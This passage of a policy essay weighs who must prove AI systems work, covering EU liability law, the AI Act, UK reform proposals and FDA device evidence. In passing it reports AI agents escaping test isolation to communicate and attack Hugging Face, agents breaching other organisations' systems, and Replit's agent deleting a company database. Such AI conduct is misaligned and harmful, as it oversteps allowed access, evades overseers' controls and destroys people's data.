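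Article 60 lets developers test a system with one of the listed uses in real conditions before sale. The developer sends a plan to the national authority, and in most countries the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The test can last six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants normally have to give informed consent and can leave at any time, and the developer must be able to reverse or ignore the system's decisions about them. These are good protections, but they make the participants volunteers, who may differ from the people the system will later be used on. Developers don't have to run such a test and can rely entirely on controlled settings if they think those are enough.

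After the sale, both the developer and the deployer must monitor the system. A deployer that has reason to think the system is dangerous must stop using it and tell the developer and the authorities, and the developer has a separate duty to report serious incidents. For less serious problems, the developer relies largely on information from deployers. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions, but it imposes no general duty to measure accuracy locally. A hospital could therefore comply without running a silent test like Mass General Brigham's, unless the instructions required one. The hospitals that tested Epic's second sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds, so a developer that takes Article 72 seriously ought to ask for local results.

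### Most developers assess themselves

In seven of the eight listed areas, the developer carries out the Article 43 conformity assessment itself, and no outside review is required before sale. It checks its own quality management, documentation and design process against the Act, signs a declaration that the system complies, and puts the CE mark on it. In biometrics, the developer needs an independent assessor, known as a *notified body*, unless it fully follows official European standards, in which case it can choose to assess itself.

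AI inside a regulated product mostly goes through the checks that already exist for that product. European rules on medical devices generally require a notified body to review software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a sepsis alarm would get an outside review. A system that screens job applicants or looks for benefit fraud would not, so a modern version of MiDAS that learned from data could go on sale in Europe with only its developer's own assessment. This difference comes more from the history of product regulation than from the harm each system can do.

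Self-assessment still puts a burden of proof on the developer, which must demonstrate compliance if a national authority asks and can be fined if it can't. The authority doesn't have to find the fault itself. This resembles the American rule that advertisers must have evidence before they make a claim, but improves on it by requiring the developer to record the evidence in a prescribed form and keep it for ten years. Both rules have the weakness that someone has to ask for the evidence. If a developer follows the official standards, its system is presumed to comply, and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

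Those standards were late, which was one of the main reasons for delaying the high-risk rules. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved the start of the rules for the eight listed areas from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the start of those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already in use when the rules start are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. The exemption gives a company with a doubtful hiring tool a good reason to start selling it before December 2027.

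### Suing the manufacturer

The new liability directive replaces one from 1985. Under both, a manufacturer that was not careless is still liable for a defective product. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. For AI, the most important changes are that software, including software that runs in the cloud, now clearly counts as a product, and that courts can make up for some of the evidence an injured person can't get.

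In a hypothetical case, a sepsis alarm goes on sale in 2029, and its maker states in the instructions that it catches 80% of cases. A woman comes to hospital with an infection. The alarm gives her a low score all night, and doctors recognise the sepsis only in the morning. She survives but loses a leg.

She can easily show damage, because the directive covers personal injury and the resulting losses, including lost earnings, the cost of care and, if national law allows it, pain. She sues the developer. If it is based outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative. The hospital is not normally liable under the directive, although she may be able to sue it for negligence. The hospital could count as the manufacturer if it had built the alarm for its own use, or had substantially changed a bought product without the developer's consent. Local training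 that the developer recommends would probably leave the developer responsible.

She knows almost nothing about how the alarm works. Under Article 9 of the directive, she needs only enough evidence to make her claim plausible, for example hospital records showing that her score stayed low while her blood pressure fell, and a doctor's opinion that this was odd. The court must then order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, such as test results, complaints and performance data from other hospitals. The order can cover only what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can keep trade secrets confidential. But the developer could not withhold evidence just because it is secret, as the officials who ran Idaho's Medicaid formula did at first. If the developer refuses to disclose, the court presumes that the alarm was defective.

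If it complies, the fact that the alarm missed her is not enough to show a defect, since even an alarm that works as advertised misses one case in five. A product is defective if it is not as safe as a person is entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts have to consider how the manufacturer presented the product and, if its purpose is to prevent harm, any failure to do so. They can't find it defective merely because a better version came out later.

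The disclosed data show that the alarm caught only 45% of cases at hospitals like hers. Article 10 now gives her a shortcut, because a court must presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage. By 2029 the AI Act's accuracy rules should apply to the alarm, and a system that catches 45% of cases instead of the declared 80% has probably broken them. (A court would also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, such as an alarm that gave every patient a score of zero.)

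Causation is harder. Suppose that an alarm with 80% sensitivity would have caught all the patients this one caught, and more. Of every 100 patients with sepsis, the actual alarm missed 55, and the alarm in the instructions would have caught 35 of those, or 64%. Suppose also that 25% of patients like her lose a limb if treatment starts in the morning, but only 10% if it starts at night. The delay then accounts for 60% of the amputations among patients treated late. If a working alarm would always have led to treatment at night, the chance that the defect cost her the leg is

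$$0.64 \times 0.60 \approx 0.38$$

If she had to prove causation by a preponderance of the evidence, she would lose. But once the alarm counts as defective, the court must presume causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect, and late treatment of sepsis does lead to amputations. The developer then has to show that the defect was not the cause, and on these figures there is a 62% chance that it was not.

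The outcome depends on the national standard of proof, which the directive does not set. If a court needs only to find something more likely than not, 62% is enough for the developer, and she still loses. German judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true, and 62% is well short of that. Neither side could prove its case there, so the developer, which now has the burden, would lose. Judges are often reluctant to decide a case on statistics alone, and they would have other evidence about her, but the presumption helps claimants more in some countries than in others.

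The same is true of the presumption written with complex technology in mind. Even after disclosure, a claimant may face "excessive difficulties" in proving defect or causation, for instance because she would have to explain how a neural network reached its score. The court must then presume whichever she can't prove, provided she shows that it is likely. This makes her task easier where a judge would otherwise have to be convinced, but changes little where the ordinary standard is "more likely than not", because showing that something is likely is then nearly the same as proving it.

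### The developer's defences

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, and it also has several defences, which it must prove. It might argue that the alarm was accurate when it went on sale and got worse later, as happened with all four systems Kopanitsa followed. This defence fails if the cause was within the developer's control and was either its own software or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A developer that can update its alarm remotely will therefore find it hard to use this defence.

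The developer might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so failing to look is no excuse, and current science allows alerts to be compared with later diagnoses. Member states that already exclude this defence, such as Finland and Luxembourg, may continue to do so. Others may exclude it only for specific categories of products, and only if this is proportionate and serves the public interest. Another defence covers defects caused by obeying the law, for example if a regulation had forced the developer to use a bad threshold. Passing a conformity assessment is not in itself a defence.

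If a nurse had overlooked another sign of sepsis, the developer would still owe the woman full compensation, because another person's mistake doesn't reduce its liability to her. The developer may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. A contract between the developer and the hospital can't limit what she can claim. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Her right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

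In Hay and Spier's model, the party without the burden of proof does best to stay silent. The directive penalizes silence once a claim is plausible, which is probably its most important reform. But a court can only order a developer to disclose evidence the developer already has, and one that never measured its alarm's performance has little to disclose. The directive therefore works much better alongside the AI Act, which requires the developer to test and monitor the system. Failing to do so may itself create a presumption of defect. Until the Act's high-risk rules start, a claimant will have to rely on older safety laws for that presumption, and there may be few that cover software outside regulated products.

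### Losses that the directive leaves out

The directive compensates only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes *pure financial loss*, meaning money lost without any of those kinds of damage. Someone wrongly accused of benefit fraud, as people in Michigan were, could not use it to recover the penalty, and neither could a freelance writer use it to recover income after losing a client because of a faulty AI detector. Discrimination and breaches of privacy do not qualify for compensation by themselves.

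Only individuals can claim under the directive, not businesses, and it excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. The founder whose company database Replit's agent deleted would have no claim, though someone who lost family photographs in the same way might. The directive also exempts free, open-source software developed outside any business, so the two Norwegian students who put their AI detector online would not be liable under it.

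Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, even if they injure someone years from now. The new rules originally applied to products that reached the market after 9 December 2026, the date that the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still gives, while the old rules covered only products from before 9 December. Neither set of rules would have covered a product launched on that day. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap by moving the start of the new rules.

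As of 5 December, no member state had missed the 9 December deadline for putting the directive into national law. If one does, an injured person there can't sue a company under the directive itself, because directives bind governments, not private firms. Courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the person might be able to claim damages from the state, but compensation could be delayed by years.

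### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped some of the people the product rules leave out. It dealt with fault-based claims under national law, so it could have covered companies as well as individuals, and financial loss or discrimination where national law did. It would also have applied to deployers. For example, a bank customer wrongly refused a loan could have asked a court to order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system. If the customer then proved that the bank had broken a relevant duty, the court could have presumed that this fault led to the system's decision.

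The proposal was fairly modest, because the customer would still have had to prove the fault and show that the decision caused the loss. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Customers can still bring such claims under the separate laws of the 27 member states, but without the help the proposal would have given them.

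The argument resumed in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems. In a European Parliament debate on 22 October, Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the proposal back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that AI companies should answer for harm as the charger's manufacturer would. She wants a liability law that also covers the development and testing of AI. Stanciuc adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

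Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish MEP who led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that Europe needs less regulation and already has a complete set of rules in the AI Act, parts of which have not yet taken effect. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also said the Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, notes in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that the Commission gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only in August. It began sending companies requests for information a few weeks later.

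The AI Act mainly lets regulators inspect, restrict and fine. It doesn't pay anyone for their losses, so although it is reasonable to see how new rules work before adding more, the Act can't fully answer a complaint about compensation. The comparison with a phone charger is also flawed, because the new product rules already cover AI that injures a person or damages their home. They would not cover the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing site Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, because Hugging Face is a company and because a developer can escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. The gap is therefore narrower than the debate suggested, and consists mostly of financial losses, harm to businesses, and accidents during testing.

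Some on the centre-right share these worries. Uuk names Axel Voss, a German member of Kokalari's political group who led Parliament's work on the withdrawn directive, among those who see gaps in the law. Uuk says Voss has also criticised the Commission's enforcement of the AI Act.

### The proposal for England and Wales

England and Wales are considering similar changes. Their current law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, is based on the 1985 European rules, and it is unclear whether downloaded software counts as a product under it. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) notes a further problem, that courts judge whether a product was defective at the time it was supplied. A person injured by a system that became dangerous after a later update may therefore have no claim.

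The Law Commission's *Product liability*, which opened a consultation on 8 October 2026, provisionally proposes to treat software and AI systems as products, however people receive them. The definition would also include design features of social media and other online platforms. People could claim for lost or corrupted data and for damage to property that they use both privately and for work. A new framework would cover psychiatric harm. The existing defences would stay, with changes to fit digital products. The main proposals would not compensate people for pure financial loss.

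The Law Commission also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect, along with a "risk-sharing mechanism", for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. It notes that claimants under the present Act may struggle to prove defect and causation, especially in complex technical cases. "Exceptional" sounds stricter than the EU's "excessive", and a court could decide that difficulties found in nearly every AI case are not exceptional. Risk-sharing could be fairer than anything in the directive if it means dividing a loss when a court can't tell from the evidence who should bear it. The woman with the sepsis alarm had a 38% chance of being right about the cause, but under the European rules she recovers everything or nothing.

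Under the proposal, English criminal courts would still presume that a computer was working properly, while civil courts would presume in some claims that the software was defective. Criminal courts have more reason to be careful about computers, because a criminal defendant risks prison while the maker of a faulty product risks money.

The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final recommendations late that year. Parliament would then have to pass a law. The government has promised a separate consultation in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) describes it as building on the product liability review. It could lead to liability for some of the business losses that product liability law does not cover, such as the estimated £1.9 billion that the 2025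 attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy.

Northern Ireland still follows some EU law on goods, and *Product Liability reform*, a note from the law firm CMS, says it will adopt the new directive by 9 December 2026. If the same alarm missed a patient in Belfast and a patient in London, the Belfast patient could therefore have a right to the developer's test results, and the benefit of the European presumptions, years before the London patient.

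## The argument over who should have to prove what

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must be able to show that it is accurate enough, although in most areas the developer does the assessment. Some people want every country to go further. Others would put more of the burden on deployers, and others think nobody should need permission to release an AI system. Nearly all of them want somebody to test AI systems, but they disagree about what should happen when nobody has.

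### Making developers prove it

Raji and colleagues think a product that doesn't work does not belong on the market, so somebody has to find out whether it works before it is released. The usual candidate is the developer. The *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023), by the American advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now, and EPIC, would make companies prove at every stage of a system's life that it is not harmful and that it works as advertised. The groups see the alternatives as trusting companies' goodwill or leaving the job to underfunded agencies and people who have already been harmed. They take drug approval as a guide. A company tests a drug in stages, and only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials is approved. The groups are not necessarily asking for an "FDA for AI", since they think AI needs a faster and more flexible process.

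The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a U.S. agency that advises the president, reached a similar view the next year in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024). The report says those who release AI systems should be responsible for proving that the systems perform as claimed, for as long as they are in use. It suggests independent certification for some systems. Mandatory certification before release would amount to a licence, and NTIA thought it impractical to require this of all AI systems. OpenAI had told the agency that it supported licences for the most capable future models.

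Two proposals for licensing are more detailed. In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2017) proposed a federal agency that would approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before they could be sold. The maker of a driverless car might have to show that it was as safe per mile as a typical vehicle from 2012. The agency could also attach conditions, such as limiting a system to highways. Tutt argues that buyers can't easily judge such algorithms, that it is hard to trace the harm they do to a responsible person, and that some failures would be grave. He also draws heavily on the FDA's history to argue against waiting for a disaster before regulating algorithms. In 1937, a Tennessee company sold a children's medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid without testing it for toxicity, and more than 100 people died. Congress gave the FDA the power to review drugs before sale the next year.

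Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, would make high-risk AI unlawful until its provider shows that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. They also make the good point that a regulator that waits until people depend on a system risks hurting them whether it acts or not. By the time Italy's privacy regulator acted against Replika, a companion chatbot, in 2023, many people had become attached to it, and some users were distressed to lose it. The hospitals that had built their routines around Epic's sepsis alerts faced a milder version of the same problem.

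The best reason for putting the burden on developers, I think many of these writers would agree, is that evidence may not exist otherwise.

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who points out that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

### Making deployers prove it

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues examine systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then decide something about that person, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight important systems for close study, and found at least partial evidence of each of seven flaws in all eight. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that both the developers and the decision-makers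 who use them should have to justify them.

The argument applies most strongly to the decision-makers, because several of the flaws lie in how people use a prediction. A court may correctly predict that a defendant will reoffend and respond by setting a high bail, which may make reoffending more likely. The developer can't answer for that choice and can't easily know the local population. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues describe a risk tool built on 1.5 million cases from about 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that used it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those data, so the tool's thresholds led courts to detain too many people.

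Eight systems chosen for their importance can't show that every such system has all seven flaws, and the presumption allows for exceptions. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues also set a lower bar for a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday than for a court. The bar rises with the severity of the decision, and when people have no other provider. They accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. This matters a lot in practice because the alternative is often a tired official whose decisions are also flawed.

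Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes DO-330, a standard for the software tools that engineers use when certifying aircraft. If an applicant moves an approved tool to a new operating environment, the approval lapses unless the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent to the old one. Zietsman would apply this principle only to the documents that govern AI systems, such as a chatbot's standing instructions, because aviation's rules assume software that behaves predictably. But the same default could be useful for deployers of the systems themselves, because a hospital can compare its patients with those in the original tests whether or not the software is predictable.

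### Releasing without permission

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, defends the opposite default, which he calls "permissionless innovation". He argues that people should be free to try a new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticises proposals like Tutt's.

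Several companies and groups made related points to NTIA. Engine, which speaks for start-ups, warned that licensing would create a "regulatory moat" around large companies. Trail of Bits, a security firm, said that definitions of AI are so broad that a general licensing scheme would impede the use of ordinary software. The International Center for Law & Economics worried that a developer might have to wait for permission even to correct an error in a system already in use. Such a delay would be a problem for a company like Waymo, which needed new software to keep its cars out of construction zones.

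The worry that testing requirements would protect large companies from competition is reasonable, because a test that costs $2 million is a small expense for OpenAI and may be a start-up's whole budget. Malgieri and Pasquale would therefore apply the requirements first to the largest companies, or to systems that affect more than a million people. This would spare most start-ups, but a fraud detector used in a single state can ruin thousands of people without affecting a million. The amount of harm to each person seems a better criterion than the size of the company.

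In *Certified Uncertain*, Depp (2026) makes the most developed case for testing without permission. In July 2026 OpenAI put tens of thousands of AI agents through a cybersecurity test in which they were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Depp takes this as evidence that tests are valuable and that no finite set of them can certify a system as safe. People learn much of what they know about a system's faults by using it, so a government that restricts use also restricts what people learn.

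Depp proposes that developers and deployers publish assurance cases (another name for safety cases) that customers, auditors and insurers could challenge. Courts would assign liability according to who had control and who was at fault. The government could demand evidence about systems it buys, but could not decide which general-purpose models may enter the market.

Depp's approach would probably work well when the customer is also the person at risk and has some bargaining power. A large hospital group, for example, can refuse to buy a sepsis alarm without good evidence. The approach works much less well when someone else suffers from the errors. The people whom Michigan accused of fraud were not MiDAS's customers and had no contract to negotiate. An insurer will demand good tests only if it expects to pay for the harm, which depends on whether injured people can prove their claims. The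 approach would therefore leave much of the burden of proof on injured people.

Depp also warns that a licence can protect its holder from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the FDA's full premarket approval of a medical device blocked an injured patient's claims under state law. This is a good reason not to let approval block lawsuits, but a legislature can require approval without giving it that effect, much as the EU does with its conformity assessments.

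### How sure is sure enough

A simple rule can turn part of this dispute into arithmetic. Suppose a system brings a benefit *B* if it works and does harm *H* if it fails, both compared with not using it, and let *p* be the probability that it works. Using the system is better on average than not using it when $pB > (1-p)H$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

If the harm from a system that fails is nine times the benefit from one that works, the system should be more than 90% likely to work before it is used. If the harm equals the benefit, anything over 50% is enough. A system that is 70% likely to work should therefore be used only in the second case. The 50% threshold matches the "preponderance of the evidence" standard in American civil courts, and the 90% threshold is closer to "clear and convincing" evidence, although courts usually avoid putting numbers on these standards.

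A deployer can lower the threshold by making mistakes less harmful. If a review before any penalty cut the harm from nine times the benefit to three times, the threshold would fall from 90% to 75%. A small pilot limits the total damage while people learn whether the system works, but it doesn't lower the threshold, because it reduces the harm and the benefit in the same proportion.

The rule has limits. It treats a system as either working or not, but most systems make some mistakes. It also adds up benefits and harms that may fall on different people. MiDAS, for example, could save the state money while ruining the people it accused. The rule could give more weight to harm suffered by people who had no choice. If benefit and harm were otherwise equal, counting that harm double would raise the threshold from 50% to 67%.

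### Who should gather the evidence

The formula gives a standard of proof but doesn't determine who must meet it, because *p* is the same whoever estimates it. Who should gather the evidence depends on who can do so most cheaply, as in Hay and Spier's rule, and on who would otherwise gain by staying silent.

Suppose a system is 70% likely to work, and that it does $1 million of good if it works and $9 million of harm if it doesn't. A conclusive test would cost the developer $200,000, and the developer would make $300,000 from selling the system. If the developer can sell without testing, it keeps the full $300,000. If it tests and sells only a working system, it makes $10,000 on average. It therefore has a strong reason not to test, and the untested system does $2 million more harm than good on average.

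Now suppose the law requires proof before sale. The developer still makes only $10,000 on average by testing, but it would make nothing by staying silent, so it runs the test. The average gain for everyone, after paying for the test, is $500,000. An affected person could pay for the same test, but would probably have to spend much more and would first have to know that the system existed.

The same law can do damage if the system is less dangerous. Suppose the possible harm is only $1 million and the test costs $350,000. The developer would expect $210,000 in sales after testing, so it would abandon the system. Releasing it untested would have produced an average gain of $400,000. Thierer's default makes sense for systems like this one, and Tutt's makes sense for the more dangerous one.

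### When delay does more harm than good

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding up a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a medical treatment, because it could slow progress across the whole economy. Those who favour requiring approval have an equally good example of the benefits of delay. The FDA held up the sedative thalidomide for about a year because its maker's claims did not match the evidence, and during that year it became clear that the drug caused birth defects. Thousands of children worldwide were born with severe disabilities, but only a handful of them in the United States.

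Both stories fit the same calculation. Suppose a system would be in use for five years, its benefit or harm builds up evenly, and it is again 70% likely to work. A year of tests would show whether it works but use up a fifth of its life. The table gives the average value of each choice as a multiple of *B*, leaving out the cost of the tests.

| Choice | Harm is nine times the benefit | Harm equals the benefit |
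|---|---|---|
| Release now, and nobody notices a failure | −2.00 | 0.40 |
| Release now, and withdraw a failing system after a year | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Test for a year, and release only if it works | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Waiting is the best choice when the harm is large, even if someone would catch a failure within a year. If the harm is modest, releasing now is better only if someone is measuring the results and can withdraw the system. The argument from delay therefore supports release only with monitoring, and people who make it should say who will monitor the system. Hospitals had used Epic's first sepsis model for years before the Michigan study appeared in 2021, and the university itself kept using it until late 2024.

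### Whether proof is possible

Depp is right that no set of tests can rule out every failure, but the decision rule requires a probability, not certainty. Depp grants that drug trials have the same limitation. A trial can give a regulator enough confidence to approve a drug without showing that it is safe for every patient.

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue that people can trust an AI system without understanding exactly how it works. Hospitals trust surgeons without knowing how their brains reach decisions, relying instead on exams, supervised practice, records of outcomes, and the power to stop someone from operating. Konrad and colleagues want similar checks for AI. They would authorise a model only for particular uses, because a model can do well at one task and badly at another that looks similar. They cite an experiment in which AI helped consultants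 with many tasks, but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve a complex problem beyond the AI's abilities.

The objection is much stronger for catastrophic risks. If the possible harm is a million times the benefit, a system should be at least 99.9999% likely to work, and no existing test of a frontier model can justify that much confidence. A strict burden of proof would then amount to a ban. Anyone who accepts the estimate of harm should probably accept the ban too, unless the developer can reduce the harm, for example by removing the model's access to important systems.

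### How the FDA clears AI devices

Tutt and the Zero Trust framework mostly draw on the FDA's regulation of drugs when they hold up the agency as a model. AI medical devices have an easier route. Nearly all of them reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the developer carries the burden of proof but mostly has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. It does not have to run a prospective test on patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) point out in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that the older device may have had little testing either, so a gap in the evidence can pass from one device to the next.

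Of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 to registered trials. Only three of those trials mainly measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. The researchers looked for trial numbers in the FDA's public summaries and ran automated searches for publications, so they may have missed some studies. The FDA also receives information that the public doesn't see, and a program that sharpens an X-ray image may not need a trial with deaths as an outcome.

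The record is better if one counts any clinical test of performance. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Of these, 505 had a reported clinical performance study and 218 had none. The public documents for the other 180 did not make clear whether one had been done.

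Recalls give some idea of whether the missing evidence matters. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. It found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, and 109 of the recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all 510(k) devices. After adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance period, the study found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation.

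Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that pressure from investors may lead companies to launch products too early. A simpler explanation is that large companies sell more units, so more users have the chance to find a fault. A faulty device that few hospitals use may never be recalled because no one notices the problem.

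Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern before adjustment. Companies had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those with missing information. But much of the difference may come from the kind of device. Products that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. After adjustment, a typical device with no reported safety problems had an estimated 4.9% risk of recall in its first year without a study and 3.7% with one, and both estimates were very uncertain. The two studies also cover many of the same devices, so they don't confirm each other independently. Together they give modest evidence that devices tested on patients are less likely to be recalled, but they can't show that the tests are the reason.

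Even when a device has a clinical study, the study may not be a good one. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker and colleagues (2025) found reported clinical studies for 13 of 43 recalled devices, but details of the study's design for only four of the 13.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could require prospective tests, or issue clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. An expiring clearance is an attractive compromise because patients would get a promising device sooner, and the company would have to measure how well it works to keep selling it.

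### Evidence from the company that wants to sell

A company that has to supply its own proof has an incentive to choose an easy test and leave out bad results. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, and 28 of the 34 mainly measured accuracy or another indirect outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that companies claiming to judge job applicants from short videos have released no verifiable evidence that their products work.

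This is a good reason to control how companies produce evidence, but not to excuse them from producing it. Drug companies pay for their own trials, but they have to submit detailed protocols to the FDA beforehand, and FDA reviewers judge the results. A similar rule for AI could let the developer pay while someone else chose the test data and graded the answers. But the grader could become too friendly with the industry. AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* warns that such an agency could drift into "check-box certification" and give companies opportunities to capture it. Publishing the tests would help, because outsiders could notice when a regulator had accepted weak ones.

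### Splitting the burden

Developers and deployers each hold evidence the other lacks, so it makes sense to divide the job. The developer would have to prove its general claims, for example that a sepsis alarm can distinguish sick patients from healthy ones at several hospitals. The deployer would have to show that the alarm works on its own patients, with its own threshold and staff. Konrad and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which each use of a model would have a named "deployer of record". An organisation that built the model into medical care or hiring would take on the duty to verify that use.

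Epic's accuracy claims for its second sepsis model largely held up, but each health system needed its own alert threshold, which shows why both general tests and local checks are necessary. Repeating the general tests at every hospital would be wasteful, though. If these tests cost $2 million and a local check costs $20,000, 100 hospitals would spend $200 million running the general tests separately. If the general tests were run once and each hospital did only the local check, the total would be $4 million.

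The recall data give another reason to involve deployers. Ren and colleagues found that companies had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported problems in how people used them, compared with 31 of the other 872. The numbers are small, and the link between reports and recalls is partly circular, since a serious problem tends to produce both. But a developer that tests only its software is unlikely to discover problems such as nurses misreading the display.

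Small deployers are the main difficulty. A rural hospital with a few dozen sepsis cases a year can't measure an alarm's sensitivity precisely, and a strict rule might deny its patients a useful tool. Aviation's approach would help. The hospital could show that its patients, records and staffing resembled those of a hospital that had already tested the alarm, or it could pool its results with similar hospitals. Either would be much cheaper than a full study, though less reliable.

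Splitting the burden also lets each party blame the other. The developer can say that the hospital chose a bad threshold, and the hospital can say that the developer never supplied the data needed to choose a good one. The Home Office and the company behind the English tests could have had the same argument. A workable rule would therefore require the developer to hand over its test results and give the deployer the means to run a local check. A developer that refused would fail to meet its own burden, and a deployer that had everything it needed but didn't check could not use the system for high-stakes decisions.

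Updates also need a rule, since changes by either party can make old evidence out of date. The simplest rule is that whoever makes a change must show that the earlier results still apply. A developer would retest after replacing the model, and a hospital would retest after changing its records system or muting repeat alerts. Small changes would need only a brief explanation, because requiring a retest for each one would discourage people from fixing faults.

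A company that both builds a chatbot and offers it to the public would have to show on its own how well the chatbot helps the people who use it, starting with the most common questions and those where a wrong answer would be dangerous.
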